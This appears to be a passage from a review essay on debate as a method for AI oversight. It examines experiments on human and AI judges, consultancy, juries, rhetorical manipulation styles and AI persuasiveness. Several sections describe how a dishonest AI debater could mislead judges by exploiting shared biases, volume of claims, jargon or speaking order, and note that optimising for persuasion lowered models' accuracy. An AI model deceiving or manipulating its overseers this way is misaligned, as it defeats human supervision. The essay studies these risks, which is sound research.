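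Debate can still be useful, because believing the model works only if the model is trying to be honest. A developer who cannot assume honesty needs to know how a protocol performs when the model lies, and consultancy is a reasonable way to measure that. But the 10-point advantage measures how much an opponent helps when an adviser is wrong half the time, not how much more accurate people would become if they replaced their current AI assistants with debates.

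### From a hidden story to a superhuman system

Debate's proponents want to use it on systems that reason better than their judges. In these experiments, though, the judge could have answered almost any of the questions after an hour with the story. The debaters knew more, but they didn't need to reason in ways the judge couldn't follow. The journal editor, by contrast, has all forty pages of the proof but lacks the training to understand them.

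Debate may be less able to make up for a judge's weaker reasoning than for its lack of access to a text. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate exam questions before a weaker AI judge, with no hidden text, the judge did no better than it had alone. They thought this was because the judge was poor at weighing arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also used no hidden text, so that they could test a gap in ability broader than unequal access to information.

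Verified quotations make the stories even easier to judge, because the judge knows that any sentence a debater quotes appears in the story. Without that check, as Khan and colleagues point out, a liar could invent a different plot and the judge couldn't find out. The ledger in the halving example has the same role.

The check covers only the quoted words, so the judge relies on the opponent to point out if the speaker was joking or if the next paragraph reverses the meaning. The opponent can usually find the right passage because the story is only about 5,000 words long. Even so, in 26% of the debates that judges got wrong, the right answer was hard to prove with quotations.

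Many hard questions have no equivalent of a quotation. In the editor's case, Bob can point to page 31, and the editor can confirm that there is a plus sign. The editor can also tell whether it should be a minus sign if the line follows from the one above by school algebra. But if the line follows from a convention that only specialists know, Bob has to explain the convention, and Alice can dispute his explanation. A textbook might provide a quotation that both must accept, but there may be no textbook that covers a new result. In debates about science, the judge could instead check the results of experiments, and in debates about software, what the program does when it runs.

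In the 2023 debates, people could answer a question after seeing roughly 1,000 characters of a story nearly 28,000 characters long. Michael and colleagues point out that so little evidence may not be enough to convey knowledge that comes from seeing many cases, such as an expert's intuition.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but the stories are also a poor test of them. A debater who has read a short story can normally tell which of the opponent's claims is false.

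Finally, both later studies may have underestimated how well a dishonest debater can do. Khan and colleagues used models whose training had encouraged honesty, and those models sometimes conceded when assigned a wrong answer. The students in the 2023 study were willing to lie, but they may not have found the best ways to do it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have succeeded partly because the dishonest side made mistakes. A more skilled and practiced system might make fewer mistakes, and nobody yet knows whether its honest opponent would improve as quickly.

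## Does debate correct people who start with the wrong belief?

People who judge claims about vaccines or the climate usually have an opinion before they hear any arguments, whereas someone who has never read a science-fiction story has no reason to favour one answer about its plot. People tend to prefer information that fits what they already believe, which is called *confirmation bias*. Debate is only supposed to work when judges' errors don't lean the same way, but their errors will if many of them share a false belief. Two recent experiments asked people for their answers before and after a debate, which shows who changed their minds and in which direction.

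### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

The first experiment, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), used claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. The researchers surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 of them as judges. Half the judges held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

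Each judge first called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then went through three rounds with GPT-4o, which acted as either two debaters or a single consultant. The debaters and consultants could cite web pages, including unreliable ones that supported the false side. Judges could ask questions but could not see the sources. Debate and consultancy each produced 448 usable sessions.

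The last two columns of the table, calculated from the counts in the paper, show the share of initially wrong answers that became right and the share of initially right answers that became wrong.

| Judges and protocol | Right before, % | Right after, % | Wrong answers corrected, % | Right answers lost, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2 | 71.1 | 43 | 13 |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4 | 55.9 | 42 | 36 |
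| Sceptical, debate | 62.0 | 69.0 | 46 | 17 |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3 | 64.3 | 49 | 25 |
| All, debate | 63.2 | 70.1 | 45 | 15 |
| All, consultancy | 61.4 | 60.0 | 46 | 31 |

Judges' accuracy was 10 points higher after debate than after consultancy. The advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, and the second figure was not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The advantage was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, while it made sceptical judges more accurate. The difference in advantage between the groups may be due to chance (p = 0.13 in a model that allows for repeated answers from the same person).

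Debate also corrected no more wrong answers than consultancy did. Its whole advantage came from judges who started with the right answer and kept it. In consultancy, judges tended to follow the consultant. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, and judges who started with the right answer switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. If the consultant is right half the time, the corrections and the abandoned right answers roughly cancel out.

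Among judges who began with a wrong answer and at least 70% confidence in it, debate corrected 33% and consultancy 42%, a difference small enough to be chance. These results therefore don't show that adding an opposing debater makes it easier to change the mind of someone who is confidently wrong.

Debate did make people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, where lower is better. Debate improved judges' average score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, well above the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

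The comparison has a serious weakness because the debate judges were more careful on average and had more practice. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Care and practice could both help judges keep a right answer, which is where debate's advantage appeared.

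The sceptical judges are also a poor stand-in for people who start out wrong, because they were right about these claims 62% of the time before the debates, almost as often as the mainstream judges. Someone can distrust vaccines, for example, and still know that surgical masks work better than cloth ones.

For the conference version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues added human judges who assessed climate claims. They report that debate beat consultancy by 4–10% across the two topics, with the overall COVID-19 result at the top of that range.

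GPT-4o also judged debates in the role of each human participant, given that person's age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. These AI judges were right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the judge's persona and 77.3% when they didn't. The human participants were right in 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona was right in 69.8%.

That makes the personas better judges than the people they were based on, but they imitated those people poorly, matching the real person's verdict in 66% of debates. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time would agree in about 61% of cases even if their mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o without a persona matched people slightly more often, at 68%. GPT-4o also played the debaters, so this judge was no weaker than the systems it supervised. The result is a reason to study AI judges further, but a developer could not use these personas to predict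 how a real sceptic would vote.

### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose ten topics on which people were likely to hold weak beliefs or to be guessing, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror molecules (mirror images of the molecules found in living things). For each topic, participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example about whether supersonic aircraft exist, and then between two more specific statements. In one pair about supersonic aircraft, the choice was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and then lost interest.

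A person's general belief makes one answer to the specific question more likely but doesn't guarantee it. For example, someone who thinks nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft will probably not believe that a government banned them. People's two answers matched in this way about 67% of the time.

Participants then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single consultant. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Afterwards, participants answered the specific question again. Each person judged only one claim, so nobody could learn from practice. The researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507 after removing those who rushed or failed an attention check.

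Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Yet people's average confidence rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale) than after debate (from 58 to 68).

Another group read a debate on one specific question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, after a debate about the American ban, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Someone who had learned from the debate that Concorde carried paying passengers could work this out. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the second question after it.

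Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carries over to related questions, because the 58.4% accuracy is almost the same as the 57.6% in the ordinary debates. This is weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. The interval for the difference between the two debate conditions runs from −15 to +13 points, so accuracy could be much lower on related questions.

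### How much of the improvement is real?

The final accuracy of 57.6% (53 of 92 answers) is not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing would give a result at least that far from 50%, in either direction, about one time in six. The significant result is the rise from 41.3%.

The change was significant for debate but not for consultancy, which does not show that debate did better. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. A rough calculation from the published counts gives p ≈ 0.24 for the difference in final accuracy. Comparing how much each group changed gives p ≈ 0.03, but that comparison favours debate because the debate group happened to start ten points lower.

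A group that scores unusually low partly through bad luck will tend to score closer to its true level next time, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. Since 41.3% is worse than guessing, some of the rise may have this cause, but there is a limit to how much. If every participant had ignored the debate and guessed again, accuracy would have risen by 8.7 points on average, about half the actual rise of 16.3, and about half the right answers would have become wrong. Only 4 of the 38 people who started right changed to the wrong answer, while 19 of the 54 who started wrong changed to the right one.

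Two groups in the other conditions also help answer this question, because they read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Together with the first group, they make up 324 people who started close to 50%.

| Condition | People | Right before, % | Right after, % | Wrong answers corrected, % | Right answers lost, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 41 | 44 |
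| Debate only | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | 35 | 11 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0 | 63.0 | 34 | 11 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI judges | 105 | 50.5 | 54.3 | 35 | 26 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5 | 58.6 | 35 | 16 |

The combined rise of ten points is too large for guessing or an unlucky start to explain, so debate probably did help these judges. But the improvement is smaller than the headline figure, and it varied a good deal between groups that did the same thing. Even the combined rise is not clearly better than consultancy's result (p ≈ 0.1), mainly because the consultancy group had only 80 people.

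The last two columns show the same pattern as the COVID-19 experiment. Consultancy corrected at least as many wrong answers as debate did, but it also talked far more people out of right ones. In both experiments, which used different topics, models and participants, the main benefit of an opponent was to keep judges from being misled. This is still valuable, because a supervisor who keeps right answers and corrects a third of the wrong ones will become more accurate, while one who follows every confident adviser will not.

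The three debate groups included 143 people who began with the wrong general belief. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 28% before the debate to 44% after it. That is a large improvement, but most of them were still wrong after reading a correct argument beside a false one. Accuracy among people who began with the right general belief rose from 65% to 70%.

Carro and colleagues found that judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in that analysis. Only 28% of judges were that confident, though. People who had been unsure before the debate seemed to gain about four points more than those who had been confident, but that difference could be due to chance.

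The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject expert checked them. At least one is debatable. It counts as true the belief that 3D bioprinting has enabled people to fabricate human organs, but a well-informed person might object that printing organ tissue is not the same as making a working organ. If some participants classed as mistaken knew of such distinctions, their resistance to the debate would not be a failure.

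### AI judges with an assigned belief

If AI judges responded to debates as people do, researchers could test debate protocols on them cheaply. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the same questions, first without assigning them a belief, and then told them to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after the debate.

| AI judge | No assigned belief | Assigned the true belief | Assigned the false belief |
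|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |

Without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. These models already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from a debate and might get confused. When assigned the false belief, two models became more accurate, one hardly changed, and two became even less accurate. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, reading both sides strengthened whichever belief the researchers had assigned.

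Three small open models lost accuracy when they had no assigned belief. Gemma-3-4B dropped the most, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of the loss came from a tendency to pick whichever argument appeared first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side came first and 27.3% when it came second.

Each AI judge was assigned a belief, not convinced of it, and was told to respond from that perspective but revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may just have been following the first part of that instruction, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. The five judges in the table were also closer in ability to the debater than the human judges were. The mixed results are a good reason not to assume that a protocol that helps people will help AI judges, or the reverse, but they reveal less about how people hold on to false beliefs.

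### When the judge trusts the system

A judge may also start with a belief about the adviser. People who use a good AI system know it is usually right, which can make them too ready to accept its mistakes. *Confirmation bias*, the 2025 paper which noted that debate had beaten only consultants who were right half the time, reports two studies of this problem. Participants evaluated answers from a model they knew was usually, but not always, correct.

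Neither study found an overall advantage for the simple protocols it tested. In the first, showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. In the second, people did their own research online and became more confident in the system's answers, even when those answers were incorrect. Looking things up may not correct excessive trust, because people can easily search in a way that confirms the answer they already have.

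Seeing arguments for both answers could help people catch the model's mistakes without improving their accuracy overall. Suppose the model is right on 80 questions out of 100. If the arguments help people catch two more of its 20 mistakes but also make them reject two more of its 80 correct answers, they get the same number right as before. As the model becomes more accurate, there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to doubt. It then becomes hard for someone who just wants the most right answers to do better than accepting everything the model says.

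That policy would be useless for supervision, because it never catches a mistake. If a model's rare mistakes are dangerous, a developer may accept several false alarms for each one caught. The first study's results therefore favour two-sided arguments more than its overall finding suggests. People who have learned to trust a good adviser may be harder to warn when the adviser is wrong. The two experiments on prior beliefs could not test this, because their consultants gave people no reason to develop such trust.

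*Confirmation bias* also reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic experiments. It concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things that the models of the time did not. That advantage will shrink as models improve, so researchers need to test a protocol on problems that the human judge knows little about.

### Do several judges help?

Courts use juries partly because the other jurors may not share one person's mistake. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The first term is the probability that all three are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are.

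| Each judge right, % | Majority of three right, % | Majority of seven right, % |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 64.8 | 71.0 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 40 | 35.2 | 29.0 |

Voting therefore makes a group's verdict more accurate when its members are better than guessing, and less accurate when they are worse. People with the wrong general belief were right only 44% of the time after a debate, so a larger jury of them would be wrong more often.

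Adding judges may not improve accuracy if their mistakes fall on the same questions, even when each judge is right more than half the time on average. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, where a common misconception misleads them. A majority of three is then right 97.2% of the time on the first half and 21.6% on the second. That averages 59.4%, slightly less than a single judge's 60%.

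After the experiment, Carro and colleagues put people who had separately read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both improvements were statistically significant, and the researchers say voting gave the largest gains of any multi-judge protocol.

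Most of that improvement comes from the debate rather than the voting. Individual judges were right 58.6% of the time after a debate in the combined data above. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach 62.8% by majority vote, almost exactly what the groups achieved, so voting adds about four points to the final accuracy. The gain looks larger because voting also lowered the starting accuracy, by amplifying the errors of people who did worse than guessing. Weighting votes by confidence changed the final result by only two groups out of 72. Groups in which most members held the wrong general belief were still right less than half the time (41.7% with simple votes and 44.4% with weighted ones).

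Discussing the debate did not help people answer more accurately. In another condition, small groups discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes and then answered again. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who discussed the debate with two AI judges, one arguing for each answer, went from 54.3% to 57.1% accuracy, a difference well within chance. For a developer who can pay for three judges, collecting separate votes seems better than having them discuss the debate.

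### Shared mistakes

The arithmetic above treats judges' errors as accidents, but a debater rewarded for winning has a reason to look for them. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, argues that if judges make systematic errors, a dishonest debater could win by exploiting them, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

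Diversity among judges should matter more than the number of judges. Suppose, for example, that each of three judges would wrongly accept 10% of false claims. If they all accept the same 10%, a majority vote also accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, the majority accepts only 2.8%. If no false claim fools more than one judge, the majority accepts none.

However, a debater that can choose which claim to defend can look for one among the remaining 2.8% instead of picking at random, and training will reward it for finding one. Carro and colleagues say that Voudouris and colleagues see this worst case, a jury's reliability on the claims an adversary can steer the debate towards, as crucial. A jury that is much more accurate on average may be only somewhat harder to defeat this way, unless its members' errors don't overlap.

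The AI panels are a first test of part of this argument. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers assigned the true general belief to some copies and the false one to the others, so that either belief could have a majority. When most of the panel held the false belief, a simple vote was right 12.1% of the time both before and after the debate. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. This is what Voudouris and colleagues predicted for judges who share a bias.

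Discussion made these identical judges conform. Judges in the minority switched 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority, and requiring the panel to agree raised the minority's rate to 53.8%. Being right did not make minority judges less likely to switch. In panels of three, those with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. Requiring agreement lowered the panel's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

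Mixed panels, which drew on five models and gave each judge a different demographic persona, did better than panels of identical judges. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges gave up a right answer only 11.1% of the time and switched to one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised these judges' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas in panels of seven identical judges, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%.

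These results support the case for diversity, but Carro and colleagues changed the models and the personas together, so either could be responsible. Different models may also share errors learned from similar training data. The researchers didn't compare diverse and similar groups of human judges. They also didn't test voting with mixed AI panels, although separate votes had worked better than discussion among identical judges, and diversity is supposed to help by making judges less likely to share errors.

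The debaters in these tests were easier opponents than the ones Voudouris and colleagues have in mind. They argued for statements the researchers had fixed in advance, and they had not trained against the jury. A debater that had practised on the same jury for thousands of rounds could learn which mistakes most jurors share.

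## How far can presentation and persuasion sway a judge who hears both sides?

Some mistakes that judges share have nothing to do with the subject of the debate. People may favour the longer argument, the one with more technical terms, or the one they read first. A debater can exploit these habits on any question, without knowing what the judges believe about it.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. An honest debater can improve the verdict of a biased judge who is willing to reconsider by pointing out the bias. But if the judge accepts anything that fits the bias, debaters learn to make arguments that fit it, and the verdict gets worse. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and does harm below it. They call this only an intuition, and add that the threshold could vary so much between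 questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them.

No theorem can show which side of the threshold people are on, so Irving and Askell asked for experiments in which people play the debaters as well as the judge. These would test whether the winning strategy is honest for each task and judge. If honest debaters only beat beginners, that proves little, because practised liars might do better. Irving and Askell also wanted to know whether researchers can identify good judges, whether training improves them, whether their skill carries over to new subjects, and whether some styles of debate are easier to judge. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", following the example of the Good Judgment Project, in which some amateurs forecast world events better than many professionals.

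A judge can pick the wrong side even when neither debater uses clever rhetoric. In one informal trial, two debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the misunderstanding. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions.

### Detective stories in four styles

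Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested styles of argument directly. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each, one AI debater accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In the story of a stolen necklace, for example, one side pointed to the marks of a guest's heels in the carpet, and the other to a colonel's baggy suit with large pockets. Each side described the events, made its accusation and replied to the other. The debaters could interpret the facts of the story but not invent any.

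The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and reply in one of four styles and left the other side's text alone. They gave each style to the true side in half of its debates and to the false side in the other half. With two versions of each combination and one plain debate per story, there were 68 debates in total. The 369 participants judged one debate each and earned a small bonus for naming the real culprit.

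| Style | What the manipulated side does | Shift towards that side, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to the facts it chose for its opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacy | Relies on a faulty pattern of reasoning, such as a false choice | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Uses legal or technical terms that add no reasoning | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Argues at greater length than it needs to | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
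| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

With only about 75 people per style, no single style had a statistically significant effect, and the results don't show whether one works better than another. The combined effect across all styles is significant (p = 0.002). The verbosity figure is the hardest to interpret because the longer versions also contained one extra supporting reason, and a judge who responds to an extra reason isn't necessarily making a mistake.

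The 8.6 points are half of the gap between the last two rows below.

| Who used the style | Participants | Chose the first speaker, % |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 72 | 70.8 |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9 |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7 |

The first row fits poorly with the idea that style helps whoever uses it. First speakers did slightly worse with a manipulative style than without one, so the whole effect seems to come from the second speaker. The statistical model assumes that style helps both speakers equally, and its estimate for plain debates is 61%. The difference between 61% and 70.8% may well be due to chance in a group of 72, but the experiment can't confirm that style helps both speakers.

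Liu and colleagues showed every rewritten debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of selected examples of these styles, and a typical long or jargon-filled argument may have a smaller effect. The selection is fairly realistic for debate as a training method, though, because training also selects arguments that win, and does so far more thoroughly than a single round of screening.

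Second, the study used only four stories, and the 95% interval accounts for the chance of recruiting different people but not of picking different stories. The stories were also hard. The researchers chose as the innocent suspect the one whom readers of a mystery website had most often suspected. According to the published counts, people were right in 51% of the plain debates, which is no better than guessing. Style probably matters most to a judge who has no clear view of the evidence.

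In the fitted model, using one of the styles multiplies a side's odds of winning by 1.44, which gives a rough idea of how style could affect easier questions. Suppose the honest side wins 70% of plain debates on some question, which is odds of 2.33. If only the liar uses the style, the odds fall to 1.62, and the honest side still wins 62% of the time. Lying becomes the better strategy if the honest side starts below about 59%. From 55%, for example, the honest side would fall to 46%. This assumes that the multiplier is the same for easier questions, which nobody has tested, but it suggests that style of this strength is a danger mainly on close questions.

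### Noticing the manipulation

After giving their verdicts, participants said which side had seemed more biased. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% also identified the style of manipulation. About half reported some bias whether or not the debate contained manipulation.

The people who correctly identified the manipulative side had voted for it less often than the others had (48% compared with 63%). Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have recognised the manipulation and discounted the argument. But the question came after the verdict, so having rejected the argument may have made them more likely to call it biased.

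These people were no better at finding the culprit. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 51% for everyone else. This makes sense, because the manipulated side was telling the truth in half of the debates, so a judge who marks down every wordy or jargon-filled argument will reject some true ones. Any remedy that warns judges about rhetoric has the same problem, since an honest specialist may need technical terms to explain why line 31 of a proof is wrong.

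People who said they had judged debates before were no more accurate than those who hadn't, and people who said they knew about a particular bias followed it just as often as those who didn't. People who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. Experience, knowledge of the bias and confidence were all self-reported, so the superjudges that Irving and Askell hoped for may still exist, but a developer would have to find them by testing people on questions with known answers.

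### Does the first speaker have an advantage?

People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as a substantial effect of speaking order, and say they balanced the order so that its effect would not be mixed up with anything else. They balanced it across the four stories, with the true side speaking first in two and second in the other two, but the order never changed within a story.

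The table shows accuracy among the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, and how many of the six AI judges were right about the plain version.

| Story | True side speaks | People right, % | AI judges right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 72 | 3 of 6 |
| Diamond necklace | First | 66 | 2 of 6 |
| Leprechaun's trophy | Second | 51 | 5 of 6 |
| Missing briefcase | Second | 29 | 3 of 6 |

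This is in effect a comparison between two pairs of stories, so the same gap would appear without any effect of order if the last two stories were harder. They were no harder for the AI judges, which is weak evidence that order mattered to the human judges. It is weak because AI judges can have order preferences of their own, as the small open models in the previous experiments did. Swapping the speakers' order in each story would settle the question and would need no new arguments beyond the openings and replies.

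An order effect would be one of the easier biases to deal with. A developer could show half the judges one order and half the other, so that neither side gains on average. A single judge's verdict would still depend partly on which side went first.

### AI against champion debaters

The researchers wrote the instructions that set the styles in the detective debates. AI systems that choose their own words can be much more persuasive, at least when nobody argues back. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people took part in almost 19,000 text conversations across four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI model that tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. They were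 not told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI system and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

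| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems beat every group. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking to the AI system raised donations by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser by 7 pence.

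The AI systems normally answered in under a second and wrote 294 words per message, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The most useful result for debate is that when the researchers made some of the AI systems wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Both limits applied together, so the experiment doesn't show whether speed or length mattered more.

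Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes from the number of factual claims. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. However, correlations between group averages are usually much stronger than correlations among individuals. The number of claims also doesn't explain why the coached debaters were as persuasive as restricted AI systems. Going by the published increase, the debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, while those systems made 12.

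Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated with whether people felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). If judges behave the same way, a debater gains by making more claims, with no penalty for false ones unless an opponent exposes them.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), found that methods for making AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. In the study, 76,977 people each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

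Models were most persuasive when told to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. They then changed people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to appeal to moral values worked less well than the simple instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. A newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than ten otherwise.

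The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change it most. This raised the effect of a small open model with eight billion parameters from about six points to nine, about the same as a far larger commercial model. Across the study, special training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and instructions by up to 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also systematically lowered the accuracy of their claims.

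Khan and colleagues used nearly the same selection procedure, which made AI judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. The political conversations resembled consultancy, so the fall in accuracy fits that pattern. It shows that selecting for persuasiveness can lower accuracy when nothing in the protocol penalises a false claim, but it doesn't show that more persuasive debaters would mislead a judge.

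### Does persuasion in the laboratory carry over?

Several critics doubt that these experiments are a good guide to persuasion outside the lab. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts the results but describes the experiments as contrived. He guesses that AI's overall ability to persuade is between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional. He adds that decisions about fractions of a pound may not predict larger donations.

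Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, gives two examples. One campaign in the American midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. The second example is weaker because poll errors have many causes and advertisements are not conversations. But both fit his main point, that people in experiments have agreed to pay attention and most voters haven't.

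This objection does little to reassure anyone who wants to use debate, because a judge is in the same position as the participants in these experiments and is paid to read both sides to the end. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That doesn't help much either, because a judge gives a verdict straight after the debate, when the effect is strongest.

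There are better reasons to expect less persuasion in a debate. Judges know that one of the debaters may be misleading them, and they are trying to answer a question of fact correctly. Participants in the political experiments were giving their opinions on policies, which had no right answer. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Someone who changes their mind about a policy after hearing 37 claims may have been persuaded for good reasons. The experiments measure how much AI can change people's opinions, but they don't measure how often it leads people into error.

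The biggest difference is that only one side ever used a manipulative style in the detective debates, while in self-play both sides would learn any style that wins. If two copies of a model are equally persuasive, the advantage of a good style may cancel out, but the detective debates could not test this. In the example above, the honest side would be back at 70% if both sides used the style and its effects cancelled exactly.

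The two debaters' persuasive tactics may not cancel out exactly. If both debaters fill their turns with claims, the judge has to find the decisive one among dozens, and good evidence may count for less. Refuting a claim also usually takes longer than making it. If a false claim takes 20 words and a refutation takes 60, an honest debater with the same number of words as the liar can answer only one false claim in three, and a judge may wrongly treat the rest as conceded.

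In the halving argument from the original theory of debate, Bob picks one of Alice's claims and her whole case depends on it, so she gains nothing by adding more false ones. Most debates with human judges have had no such rule. The debaters exchange short essays and the judge forms an overall impression, so volume and style can sway the judge much more. The rule would help only if the honest debater could tell which claim is false.

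### What might help the judge

Limiting length has the best experimental support, but only as a way of reducing persuasion. The limits on speed and length reduced the AI systems' effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%, which still left a restricted system as persuasive as a coached champion. Nobody in that experiment had to find a right answer, so it can't show that shorter arguments lead to more accurate verdicts. A short limit removes true claims along with false ones, and some correct answers need a long explanation. Debaters trained under word limits can also adapt to them.

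Instructions alone don't enforce a length limit very well. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models a word count, some regularly wrote too much and others too little, so the researchers had to adjust the target every day to get the right average. A debate would need software that cuts off any text above the limit, as several of the experiments with hidden stories had.

Slowing the judge down is probably not enough to remove the effect of style. In the detective debates, the styles still had an effect even though participants had to keep each turn on the screen for a minimum time and the researchers excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute.

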